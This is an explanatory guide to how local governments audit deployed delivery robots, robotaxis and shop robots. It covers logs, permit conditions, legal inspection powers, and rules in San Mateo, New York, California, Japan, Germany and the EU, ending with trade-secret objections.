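# Local audits of deployed robots: inspecting logs, operating constraints and declared capability boundaries

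## What an audit of a deployed robot is, and who carries it out

An audit of a deployed robot is a systematic check of whether a robot already working among the public behaves as its operator declared and as its permit allows. Such robots include pavement robots that deliver food, driverless robotaxis, humanoid robots in shops, and robots that police departments use. The operator is the company or agency that runs the robot day to day. The manufacturer, which builds the robot or supplies its software, may be a different company, and it usually controls updates.

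Local governments have taken an interest partly because the robots arrived so fast. Serve Robotics, a delivery company, went from two Los Angeles neighbourhoods in 2023 to 40 by May 2026, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). In nearby Glendale, officials wanted to know who owned the robots, who insured them and whether anyone had told the city they were coming. Roughly 5,000 robots now make deliveries across the United States, mostly without incident, by one analyst's estimate in The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first*, though some have blocked ambulances or collided with trucks and trains. Woo, Whittington and Arkin (2018), in *Urban Robotics*, argue that cities need authority over such machines because the costs of their design, in safety and surveillance as well as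 money, fall on the people who live beside them. Some places have begun to legislate, among them San Mateo County in California, whose permit rules for commercial robots took effect in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Future Is Here!*

### An invented town with 40 robots

The running example is an invented town where one company runs 40 delivery robots on the pavements, each for 10 hours a day. The town audits 30 days of their work, which is 40 × 10 × 30 = 12,000 robot-hours. The permit caps the robots' speed at 6 km/h and bars them from one school street at set hours. Remote staff may suggest a route to a robot but may not steer it. The company has declared that the robots do not identify or follow people.

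The numbers are close to real ones. In September 2026, Glendale's council approved a one-year pilot for two operators with 30 robots each, as Butcher reported in *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras*. The San Francisco Public Works Code limits pavement robots to 3 miles an hour (4.8 km/h), while the Los Angeles transport department (LADOT) allows 5 (8 km/h) under its *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules and Guidelines* (2021).

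The speed cap, the closed street and the ban on remote steering are operating constraints, which are limits that a permit or a law places on a robot in use. The statement about identifying and following people is part of the declared capability boundary, which is the operator's or manufacturer's account of what the robot can do, cannot do and is not meant to do. This account normally covers the operational design domain (the places, speeds, weather and other conditions engineers designed the system for). The part about autonomy is called the intelligence boundary, and it covers what the robot decides alone, whether it keeps learning in use and whom it can recognise.

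An operator can break a constraint or make a false declaration without doing the other. If the town never wrote the promise about identifying people into its permit, a robot with face-matching software would breach no permit condition, but the declaration would still be untrue. Los Angeles covers this case by allowing LADOT to revoke a permit over falsified data or an intentionally misleading application.

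A dispute in Chicago centers on this kind of declaration. Two class actions accuse Serve and its competitor Coco Robotics of collecting facial and hand data through their robots' cameras, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy*. Both companies deny wrongdoing. Coco replied that it had collected no biometric data in Chicago, a claim that records could contradict. Serve replied that it does not use its data to identify individuals and that its systems "are not designed to" do so. Serve's reply is about use and purpose, and it could be true even of a camera that films faces sharply enough for someone else to identify them.

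### What the audit compares

According to the International Organization for Standardization definition reproduced by the European Union Agency for Railways, an audit is a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. An audit of a street robot compares what the operator declared, what the town permitted, what the machines and their supporting systems recorded, and what happened. The comparison for the invented town follows.

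| Matter | Declared | Permitted | Recorded | Other evidence of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Top speed in the technical specification | 6 km/h | Speed and position log | Inspector's timing over a measured distance |
| School street | Route map in the application | No entry at set hours | Position log with clock times | Sightings by parents or a crossing guard |
| Remote staff | Description of what they can do | Suggest a route, never steer | Commands sent from the remote desk | Observation of a shift, interviews |
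| Identifying or following people | Robots do neither | Nothing, unless the permit repeats the declaration | Software versions, stored images | A trial with a volunteer walking near a robot |

The simplest kind of finding is a logged breach of a limit, such as a speed of 7 km/h against a cap of 6. A mismatch between the log and what happened on the street is more serious because it casts doubt on the other entries, and finding one takes evidence that did not come from the operator. Chicago residents have supplied some through a petition to pause the city's robots, which had gathered over 350 incident reports by 8 December 2025, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025). Reports gathered through a campaign cannot be used to calculate an incident rate, since nobody counts the uneventful encounters. But an auditor can check a report that gives a time and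 a street corner against the log for that minute. If the log shows no robot there, either the resident or the log is wrong.

An audit can use non-technical criteria. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which auditors of American state and local programmes use. GAO's *Conducting the Engagement* lists laws, contract terms and a programme's stated purpose among the possible criteria. A town that licensed robots to cut car trips could therefore audit whether the robots had reduced them.

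*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI models, distinguishes verification from evaluation, and a robot audit involves both. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that no robot entered the school street during closed hours. Evaluation measures something without a prior claim, such as how long robots stand still on kerb ramps. The proposal also grades audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lower grades the auditor looks for honest error, and at the highest the auditor tries to rule out deception, which costs much more. A town with one part-time inspector will mostly work near the bottom of that scale, and its findings should claim no more certainty than that level of audit supports.

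### Reports, inspections and certificates

Much of what cities now do falls short of an audit. The most common arrangement is routine reporting. San Francisco requires holders of its pavement-robot permits to submit their test data and a list of incidents every month. LADOT asks for the number of deliveries, the route and duration of each, and a description of any collision. Auditors can use these reports, but the operator compiles them and first decides what to include. GAO's *Requirements* allow auditors to assess trend data from the audited body by running overall analytical tests on the underlying figures. In the invented town, an auditor can easily check whether the monthly report adds up to about 12,000 robot-hours; a total of 11,000 would need an explanation.

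An inspection lets the town observe the robots directly, but only for a short time. San Francisco's code entitles officials to watch at least one test session during each permit. That is a fair share of the activity under a law that allows each company three robots and the whole city nine. With 40 robots in daily service, an inspector who follows one robot through its ten-hour day sees only 10 of the month's 12,000 robot-hours, or less than 0.1%. If the robots break the speed cap in one robot-hour out of every hundred, at random, the inspector's chance of seeing a breach that day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, just under 10%, although the month contains about 120 such hours. Inspection is still useful because the inspector can time a robot over a measured stretch of pavement and check the result against the speed in the log. If the two match, the town can use the log to check the hours nobody watched.

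Certification before sale is different again, because a laboratory examines a sample of one model against a product standard. It cannot check compliance with the school-street closure, which exists only in the town's permit, and it covers only the software installed at the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that one-time assessments of AI systems generally go out of date as developers change the systems and people find new uses for them. LADOT requires operators to show a demonstration vehicle before it approves a permit. That check has the same weakness, although it at least takes place in the city where the robot will operate.

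### How a robot senses, decides and acts

A delivery robot runs through the same loop many times a second. Software uses measurements from cameras, laser rangefinders, satellite positioning and wheel sensors to estimate where the robot is and what surrounds it. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, the motors and brakes carry out the command, and the sensors measure the result.

Each step can leave a record. Sensing may leave raw images, or only a list of detected objects ("pedestrian, 3 metres, moving left"). Planning can leave the chosen path and sometimes the alternatives the software rejected. The last step leaves the commanded speed and the speed the wheels reached. A log is a time-stamped record of any of this, made by the robot or its supporting systems. If each robot in the invented fleet logs one line per second, the fleet produces 43.2 million lines in the 30 days, so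 the auditor will search them by computer.

It matters which steps the log covers, because an error in one step can affect later ones. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner then began to pull over when the car should have stayed still. An auditor with only the motor commands would see an orderly pull-over, and would also need the record of how the software interpreted the scene to find the fault.

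Older robots planned with rules that engineers wrote by hand. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that rule-based methods allow engineers to verify a system before it goes into use, but suit limited domains where designers can predict the context. The context on a busy pavement is hard to predict, so many newer robots rely on a learned policy, which is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Some robots also use learned models for sensing. Coco's robots find their position partly with vision models trained on billions of images from the game Pokémon GO, because satellite signals often fail between buildings, according to HuffPost Greece's *Διανομή φαγητού με... ρομπότ στο Λος Άντζελες*.

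A hand-written speed limiter might be a few lines of code that a competent programmer can check. A learned policy is harder to audit because it consists of a great many numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "do not follow people". A robot rewarded in training for smooth progress through crowds might learn to follow a pedestrian who happens to clear the way, even though nobody wrote an instruction to follow anyone. An auditor could discover this only from the robot's behaviour in logs and tests.

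The system also includes people. Serve describes its robots as "Level 4", by which it means that they complete most tasks alone but call a remote pilot or an on-street "robot wrangler" when they get stuck or somebody attacks them. A city cannot tell from the label how often that happens. An intervention is any occasion when a person takes over, stops, redirects or advises a robot during operation. In remote assistance, a distant person gives the robot advice or a new goal while it keeps control of its own motion. In remote driving, the person controls that motion in real time. In the invented town, a suggested left turn and a joystick command are both interventions, but only the joystick command breaks the permit. A wrangler who lifts a robot off a kerb has also intervened, though the robot's own log may show only a tilt and a stop.

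An incident is an event that caused harm, nearly did so, or obstructed other people, but each law defines it differently. Two cities' incident totals are therefore not comparable until the definitions have been compared. San Francisco's list for pavement robots includes malfunctions, tampering, public complaints and any breach of the operating rules. LADOT's list names collisions, theft, vandalism and hacking. A robot that blocks a wheelchair user for ten minutes without touching anything is plainly reportable in San Francisco once someone complains, and arguably not in Los Angeles. For robotaxis, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) would track unplanned stops of more than two minutes and of more than 15 minutes.

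The idea of one standard recorder for all this comes from aviation, where investigators have long relied on flight recorders. In 2017 the roboticists Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they called an "ethical black box".

### Which local bodies do the auditing

The permit office usually has the most direct oversight of the robots. In San Francisco, the Public Works Director sets conditions for each pavement robot permit and can suspend or revoke it. In Chicago, according to the city's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, the licensing department issues the permit and manages the pilot's terms jointly with the transport department. Transport agencies contribute data systems and engineers. Before issuing a permit, LADOT requires operators to connect to the Mobility Data Specification, a common format in which companies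 send the city information about their vehicles.

Councils seldom examine logs themselves, but they can set a programme's terms and end it. Chicago's pilot lapses in May 2027 unless the council extends it, and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors hears appeals against permit decisions. Some cities also have a professional auditor. The San Francisco Office of the Controller (2025) audited the city's ordinance on acquiring surveillance technology, which takes much the same skills as auditing a robot. Civilian police oversight boards are in a more unusual position, because the operator they check is a department of their own government.

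Several of these arrangements are weak on independence. Under the international definition of an audit, auditors must not be responsible for what they examine. A permit office that designed a pilot, collects its fees and must later recommend whether to continue has some responsibility for the result. Chicago's two departments run their programme and also assess its benefits and risks. Such offices can still collect and check records, but their responsibility for the programmes is a good reason to have the city auditor or an outside firm write the findings.

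### Who holds the evidence

Suppose a parent in the invented town complains that a robot drove down the school street at 15:10 on an afternoon when it was closed. The robot may hold a few hours of camera footage. The operator's fleet system stores its position and delivery record. If a remote worker suggested the route, the remote-assistance contractor, possibly in another country, has the message. The manufacturer knows which software version the robot was running and whether an update that week changed the map. The cloud host, which rents out the storage, can show when each file arrived. The delivery platform has the customer's order, and the town has the complaint.

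Sometimes one company fills several of these roles, as Serve does when it builds and runs its own robots. Even then, contracts with other firms affect the records. Serve's privacy policy ties data retention to "contractual obligations with our delivery partners" and allows data to be shared with vendors and used for AI training, according to TechRadar's *Chicago lawsuits claim delivery robots collected personal information without authorization*. An agreement that a city has never seen could therefore have already set how long footage is kept.

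LADOT's rules cover part of this chain by requiring the names and locations of all remote operators, proof of their training, and maintenance logs. But a permit binds only the company that holds it. To get the contractor's messages or the manufacturer's update history, the town must either make the permit holder responsible for producing them or find a legal power that applies directly to the other firms.

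## Find the legal power to inspect

A local oversight body can make a company hand over records only if a law or an agreement gives it that power. The power usually comes from a local ordinance, a permit condition, a state or national statute, or a contract. To settle the parent's complaint about a robot on the closed school street at 15:10, the invented town needs about an hour of one robot's position log. Each source of power would help the town differently.

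| Source of power | What the town could demand | How fast | Sanction for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinance | The records it names, from every company it covers | Deadlines in the ordinance | Fines, loss of the permit, sometimes prosecution |
| Permit condition | Any record the permit names, from the permit holder | A deadline the town sets | Suspension or revocation |
| State or national statute | Often nothing directly, because the records go to a state or national agency | Deadlines in the statute | Restrictions the agency imposes |
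| Contract | Whatever the company agreed to show | As agreed | Termination, or withheld payment if the town is the customer |

A council can combine an ordinance that puts a general duty on every operator with permit conditions that supply the details. Its lawyers should first check for preemption, where state or national law removes a local government's power over a matter.

### Agreements and delivery-robot permits

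Some cities have let robots operate without any written power to inspect them. The Chinese-language World Journal reported in *法規研議中 聖荷西擬允許送貨機器人上路* (2026) that Coco had 20 robots delivering restaurant meals in downtown San José in the summer of 2026, and that Serve had recently started there too. The city had only informal understandings with the two companies. Its transport staff described this as a learning period before they drafted rules, which would require a permit, proof of insurance and a promise to cover the city's legal costs. Until such rules exist, San José can ask for a log, but a company can refuse without breaking any written term.

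Glendale's council made the pilot conditional on written agreements, which the city can cancel for cause or for "convenience" on 30 days' notice, Butcher reported. To cancel for convenience, the city need not prove a breach. Cancellation is a strong threat, but it would take 30 robots off the street without producing the missing log. An agreement of this kind should therefore state that the duty to hand over records continues after it ends. A city that buys or leases robots for its own use can put the same duty in the contract and withhold payment until the records arrive. Police departments may also face separate laws on equipment.

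Permits give a city more control because a company needs one to operate. An earlier version of San Francisco's system would have banned delivery robots outright, according to RetailWire's *San Francisco limits robots on its sidewalks*. The compromise that the supervisors passed in 2017 confined them to industrial areas and required a human monitor at all times. With no more than nine robots in the city, officials could reasonably ask for all the test data every month. But permit conditions bind only companies that apply for a permit, so a city also needs a rule against operating without one. A 2019 San Francisco ordinance treats the unpermitted use of "emerging technology devices" as an obstruction of the public right-of-way. Washington DC began with a pilot law in 2016 and later made its permit system permanent. Its transport department issues the permits.

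Infobae's *Miami-Dade busca regular los robots de reparto con límites de velocidad* (2026) describes a draft ordinance that would require permits for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County, Florida. County commissioners were due to vote on it on 17 November 2026. The county would issue permits in unincorporated areas and each city would issue its own, and permits would last up to a year. Applicants would have to identify every robot, describe its operating area and name a contact available at all hours. They would also have to supervise the robots in real time and report any injury or property damage within 24 hours. The fine for operating without a permit or insurance would be $500. Any other violation would carry a fine of $250 the first time and $500 after that.

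A county official estimated that enforcement would take two more inspectors and a clerk, at $251,773 a year in pay and benefits, and warned that permit fees and fines might not cover it. To cover it with fines alone, the county would need about 1,000 first violations a year at $250 each. A county should not want to depend on that many violations, and two inspectors would struggle to prove them. The duty to supervise robots in real time could make enforcement cheaper if the county can use the data this supervision requires. An operator that watches its robots live must have their current positions, and a permit condition could require it to save that data and supply it on request.

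For the invented town, such a condition might require the permit holder to supply a named robot's position, speed and remote-command records for any named hour within two business days of a written request. It should cover records held by contractors and set a minimum retention period. If the company deletes its position logs after seven days and the parent complains on the eighth, the records will be gone before the town can request them. The town should also add a penalty smaller than revocation, such as suspending one robot until its log arrives, because a council will hesitate to end a popular service over a single missing file.

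### San Mateo County's robot ordinance

San Mateo County, just south of San Francisco, has extended permitting to robots inside businesses. In August 2026 its supervisors adopted Supervisor Ray Mueller's resolution directing staff to draft an ordinance. The public broadcaster KQED reported that the resolution noted California's lack of a comprehensive framework for the commercial use of humanoid robots. The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) reports that the board advanced the draft 4–0 in September. The ordinance took effect on 29 October 2026.

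The law firm Jackson Lewis set out the ordinance's terms in a National Law Review article. A "covered robot" is an untethered physical machine, fully or partly autonomous, that mimics, replaces or supplements human movement or activity. To be covered, it must also operate at an establishment that sells goods or services and serves the public. The ordinance exempts stationary kiosks, fixed-path automation, toys under 30 pounds for personal use, and robots used only in private homes.

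That definition doesn't require a human shape, so a wheeled machine that carries plates through a restaurant would probably count, as would a humanoid greeter. The draft covered robots with rechargeable lithium-ion batteries and cameras or sensors, according to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026). Jackson Lewis mentions neither feature in its account of the final definition, so a business whose robot runs on another kind of battery may still be covered.

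The ordinance applies only in the county's unincorporated areas. Redwood City and the county's other cities make their own rules. Even in unincorporated areas, it is unclear whether the ordinance covers pavement robots. A restaurant that keeps a delivery robot on its premises looks like a covered establishment, but a fleet that only drives past businesses may not "operate at" any of them.

A business needs a permit for each robot at each location, and must renew it every year. It must also get a new or updated permit before it adds a robot or moves one to an unlisted site. The permits give the county a register of robots, which an auditor needs first because drawing a fair sample requires knowing the size of the fleet.

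The application is the county's first chance to see evidence. It must include:

- the manufacturer and model, with any recall notices;
- incident and malfunction logs;
- third-party safety audits;
- plans and certifications for emergency manual shutdown, accessible pathways, battery safety, insurance, privacy, human supervision and, where relevant, food safety;
- an economic impact assessment and a binding workforce plan.

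A robot new to the county has no local history, so any log entries must come from earlier use elsewhere. An empty log may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody recorded the problems. The county should also ask how many hours the log covers, because two malfunctions in 100 hours is 100 times the rate of two in 10,000 hours.

An auditor can check some of the other promises without any robot data. Whenever a robot works in a customer-facing or public area, a trained human supervisor must be on the premises, which a customer could check with an unannounced visit. Under the workforce plan, the business must do at least one of three things for workers the robot displaces: move them to equivalent jobs at no less pay and keep them for at least six months, give them 60 days' written notice and at least four weeks' severance, or pay the county a fee towards job transition services. Payroll records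 would show whether it did so.

Once it has a permit, the business must tell the county about any material change in how or where it uses a robot, within five business days of discovering the change. If it knows or has reason to believe that a robot has harmed a person or an animal, or been in an incident that threatens public safety, it must stop using that robot immediately. It then has five business days to report to the county's Code Compliance office. If a shop's robot knocked down a customer on Friday 4 December 2026, the shop would have to stop using it that day and report by Friday 11 December. Miami-Dade's draft would allow only 24 hours. A camera system could record over its footage within five business days, although taking the robot out of use may preserve whatever it stores on board.

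Businesses must also keep a public complaint log, allow inspections on reasonable notice, and retain permit-related records for at least three years after the permit expires. If a permit ran from 1 November 2026 to 31 October 2027, the business would have to keep its records until at least the end of October 2030, which is almost four years for a record from the first week. Complaint logs and incident reports are clearly "permit-related", but a business could argue that second-by-second sensor data is not. The county would be wise to settle this before it needs the data.

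Violations can bring fines, suspension or loss of the permit, and other civil, administrative or criminal consequences. The risk of losing the permit, even briefly, probably matters most, because a business that depends on its robots loses more from a week without them than from a modest fine.

Jackson Lewis doesn't describe a required log format or a test of a safety auditor's independence. It also doesn't say what a safety audit must examine, how much notice is reasonable, or whether a software update is a "material change". Anyone who relies on the ordinance should look for these points in its full text and in the guidelines the county issues under it. If they are missing, the county could supply several through its application form, such as by requesting logs as a table with a time, a robot number, a software version and a description of each event. Independence needs more care, because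 without a test for it a business could submit a report by the manufacturer's own consultant. California has created a registry of AI auditors, according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026). A registry may help a county find an auditor, but a registered auditor can still have a financial tie to the company under review.

### How New York City's compulsory audits worked

New York City has required businesses to commission outside audits of some hiring software since July 2023, when it began to enforce Local Law 144 of 2021. The law covers software that scores or sorts job applicants and substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before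 using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones.

The city's rules define who counts as an independent auditor and what the auditor must calculate, and a robot ordinance has to do both. The rules exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone with a job or a financial interest at the employer or the vendor. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most-selected group. If the tool picks 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Readers can compare reports because every auditor calculates the ratio the same way. However, the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

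Few employers published anything. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. As the title suggests, these figures are hard to interpret, because each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law, and an employer that decides its software isn't covered doesn't have to post anything. An outsider therefore cannot tell an employer with no covered tool from one that is breaking the law.

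Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that the city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints, but rejected applicants have little way of knowing that software played a part in the decision.

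San Mateo avoids part of this problem. A robot in a shop is visible, so a customer or a competitor can report one that has no permit. The county can also use its permit register to see exactly who owes it an audit, while New York has no comparable way of knowing. New York's experience suggests that the county should read the audits it receives and repeat some of the checks. It should also define the test in advance. The test might measure how far a robot travels before stopping from full speed when a person steps in front of it, over a fixed number of trials. Without such a definition, one auditor may test braking while another reviews the manual, and both will call the result a safety audit.

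### California's rules for driverless vehicles

California keeps most of the power over robotaxis at state level. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits, and on 28 April 2026 it adopted its largest revision of the rules since it first allowed driverless testing in 2018. The revision implements AB 1777, a 2024 law that lets police act when a driverless car breaks the vehicle code. The Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting (2024), who wrote the law, said AB 1777 would give the DMV more information for adjusting permits after repeated problems.

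A California police officer who sees a driverless vehicle apparently break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The law firm Covington says this power began on 1 July 2026, which matches AB 1777, although the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives 1 January. The notice records the alleged violation, the number plate, the date, time and place, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The officer leaves it where the vehicle's registration and insurance papers are kept.

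The manufacturer then has 72 hours from receipt to pass the notice to the DMV. If the officer reasonably believed that the driving posed a clear danger of injury to others, the officer can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the limit to 24 hours. An auditor should ask what the company counts as receipt, since hours may pass before an employee finds a paper notice left in an empty car.

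The DMV may follow up with a request for data. According to the committee's paper, this can include video from the start of the stop, the vehicle's speed and acceleration, and plots of its distance from, and speed relative to, anything in its collision path. An engineer can use the plots to work out whether the car left a safe gap, and the video can show whether the software should have detected the hazard.

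The notice carries no set fine, and the police have no duty to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV learns of a violation from the company that committed it. A city can check this reporting cheaply if its police number their notices and keep duplicates. If they issued 60 in a quarter and the DMV received 57 for that city, comparing the two lists would show which three were missing. The comparison covers only violations that an officer saw and wrote up, so it cannot give the fleet's true violation rate.

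The DMV penalizes companies through their permits. Under the 2018 rules it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either. The committee's paper lists actions against only two companies, Pony.AI and Cruise. Pony.AI lost its permit after a test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. Federal investigators traced the fault to a small rounding error that made the driving system shut down, and the company corrected the code. In August 2023, Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and stalled at junctions. The DMV had no formal penalty milder than suspension, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. That October, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The DMV revoked the company's permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging began.

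The new rules make that improvised middle course a formal power. The DMV can limit the number of vehicles a company operates and the hours, areas, road types or weather in which it operates them, and it can require a test driver or support worker on board. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer submits data on how it has corrected the problem. The DMV can also send a "Preliminary Information Notice" demanding information about violations, unpermitted operation or risky behaviour, and it can act against a company that doesn't reply. Graduated sanctions make the threat behind such a demand more believable, because a company may doubt that the state would close its whole service over one late answer but can easily imagine losing night-time operation in one district.

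The DMV also gets more information before a vehicle enters service. Covington explains that manufacturers must now submit a safety case, a document that describes how the system works and gives evidence on at least 14 safety areas. The department can hire outside experts to assess it, and promises to handle confidentiality through their contracts. A company must also seek a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including a new level of automation or new days of operation. By contrast, the federal road safety agency for years only invited companies to submit voluntary self-assessments, which tended to be general narratives, and it did not review them.

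A city has a legal right to almost none of this evidence, but it can start a process. Besides issuing notices, its emergency officials can send an electronic message that closes an area to driverless vehicles during an emergency. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, and the department may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose vehicles violate the closure.

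A city can audit part of that duty from its own records. If the fire department sent the message at 14:00 and a robotaxi entered the closed street at 14:09, a time-stamped photograph would prove the entry. A car still inside at 14:03 is weaker evidence of a violation, because the two-minute limit applies to the manufacturer's instruction, and the car may have received it in time but met a blocked junction. Only the manufacturer's message log would show whether the instruction was sent in time, and the city would have to ask the DMV to request that log. The same regulations add new categories of event that companies must report to the state. Companies must still meet the separate requirements of the California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxi services.

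### Japan and Germany

Japan gives more of this work to regional bodies. Each prefecture has a public safety commission, a civilian board that supervises the prefectural police. Since April 2023, the amended Road Traffic Act has required the commission's permission to run the most automated kind of driverless vehicle service now on the roads. The commission must consult the mayor of each municipality on the route before it decides. Later, the commission, rather than the municipalities, can demand reports and documents from the operator, send police staff to inspect its premises, and suspend or revoke the permission.

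Small delivery robots are regulated less strictly. The operator needs no permit but must notify the commission at least a week before the robot goes out. The robot must follow the rules for pedestrians and travel at no more than 6 km/h, the same limit as in the invented town. The law defines these robots partly by whether a person can operate them remotely, so the town's ban on remote steering would fit poorly with it. The commission learns from the notification who is operating and where, but it can't refuse permission. It can intervene only afterwards, by issuing instructions to an operator that breaks the rules.

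Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021, specifies the required data more exactly than any of the American local rules. The registered keeper of an autonomous vehicle must store records that include its position, the times when the autonomous function was turned on and off, speed and acceleration, weather and surroundings, software status, the quality of the data connection, and commands sent to the vehicle from outside. The keeper must save these records on particular occasions, such as an accident or near-accident, an unplanned evasive manoeuvre, a fault, or an intervention by the "technical supervisor". This is the person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre remotely.

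Federal and state authorities can each collect these records for their own tasks. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the vehicle and can collect data to check that it operates safely. An authority designated under the law of each German state approves the area where the vehicle may drive. It can collect the data it needs from the keeper to check that the area is suitable and that the operator observes the conditions of the approval. If a shuttle's approval excluded a street near a school, the state authority could ask for the position records of a disputed trip, and a keeper who claimed to have none would be admitting a breach. A town drafting its own permit could borrow the German list almost unchanged. But because data are stored only on listed occasions, an uneventful drive down a forbidden street may go unrecorded, so the town would also want a continuous record of position.

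### The European Union's machinery and AI rules

European Union law will soon require robots to keep certain records, but it gives local bodies little access to them. The 2023 Machinery Regulation applies to machinery that companies place on the market from 20 January 2027. It should cover most pavement robots and commercial humanoids, while robotaxis come under separate vehicle-approval law. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, sets two retention periods.

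The longer period, five years, applies to a log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine reaches the market. "Intervention" has a narrower meaning here than in a robotaxi log. The same annex requires machinery to collect evidence of legitimate or illegitimate interventions in its software, which suggests that the log concerns people who alter the machine and may not include a remote worker who suggests a turn. The shorter period, one year, covers data on the decisions of software-based safety systems. It appears among the requirements for machines with fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour that work with some autonomy. A manufacturer might argue that this description excludes a learned policy that stays fixed after training.

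Suppose a robot receives new safety software on 1 March 2027 and brakes late for a child the same day. The record of the software version must be kept until 1 March 2032, but the data on the braking decision must be kept only until 1 March 2028. An investigator who arrives in the summer of 2028 could establish which software version was running but might have no data on the braking decision.

Access to these records is even more limited. The manufacturer must build the machine to produce them, but they serve only to show that the machine meets the annex, and only after a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. A town council is not normally such an authority, and its complaint about a closed school street concerns a local rule that is not in the annex. The council can send its evidence to the national body that supervises product safety and ask it to make the request. This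 may work if the evidence points to a safety defect, such as repeated late braking. For local constraints, a European town needs its own permit condition or contract, just as an American town does.

The EU's AI Act classes AI that performs a safety function in certain machinery as high-risk, which would have required the AI to record events automatically and the logs to be kept for at least six months. Under the AI Omnibus, an amending law on which the Council and the European Parliament reached agreement in May 2026, the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission is to add corresponding health and safety requirements to the machinery rules through secondary legislation. Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers overlapping obligations for the same machine.

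Until the Commission does so, an auditor who wants to know what a pavement robot in the EU must record should start from Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act still matters for some uses, such as remote biometric identification, which it lists as high-risk whatever device the software runs on. The Omnibus postponed the duties for that list to 2 December 2027. If a delivery robot matched passers-by against a database of faces, the AI Act would therefore cover the matching, while the Machinery Regulation would still cover the robot's brakes.

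## Answer claims of trade secrecy, privacy and unlawful search

The invented town now has its permit condition and uses it to follow up the parent's complaint about the school street at 15:10. It asks the company for that robot's position, speed and remote-command records from 15:00 to 16:00, and for ten minutes of its street video. The company refuses, saying that the records contain trade secrets, the video shows people who never agreed to be filmed, and a town cannot search a company's files without a judge's approval. All three objections have some basis in law, but none justifies withholding everything.

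### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that its owner takes care to keep private and that has commercial value because competitors do not know it. Some robot logs probably qualify. If a log lists the paths that the planning software considered and rejected, with the score it gave each one, a rival could learn how the software weighs a nearby pedestrian against a late delivery. The company may have needed years of testing to develop that scoring.

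The town needs little of this. Anyone on the pavement could have seen where the robot was at 15:10 and roughly how fast it was going. For the remote commands, the town needs only the time and type of each one ("route suggested" or "steering"), not the screens that staff used. The company's claim gets stronger as the town asks for more. A month of positions for all 40 robots would show a rival which streets bring in orders and when, so the company can fairly ask to have the whole set protected, even though each position was visible from the street.

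Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, went to court over such a claim in 2022. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022) recounts that Waymo applied in early 2021 for a permit to deploy driverless cars and marked its application confidential. That October, the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the application under California's Public Records Act. The DMV let Waymo black out what it considered secret. Government Technology reported that the deletions included some of the DMV's own questions. After the requester challenged the deletions, Waymo gave up a few of them, and the DMV then said it would release everything unless a court stopped it.

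Waymo sued the California DMV to protect details of its emergency backup system, how its cars handle certain conditions, and its internal process for assessing collisions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo sues the California DMV to keep driverless crash data secret* (2022). A safety auditor would very much want to read about the collision assessment process.

The judge granted a preliminary injunction keeping the material secret while the case continued. Under California's Evidence Code, the owner of a trade secret may refuse to disclose it unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud "or otherwise work injustice". The judge saw no evidence of either and thought Waymo was very likely to win. But the DMV did not oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared, which seems to have been a key factor, according to the Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules*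 (2022). The ruling is therefore a poor guide to what a court would do if a city or an injured pedestrian explained why the information mattered.

Trade secrecy is an even weaker reason to refuse an inspector than to withhold records from the public. The DMV already had all the records in the Waymo case, because Waymo had to supply the information to get its permit. The suit concerned only their release to the public.

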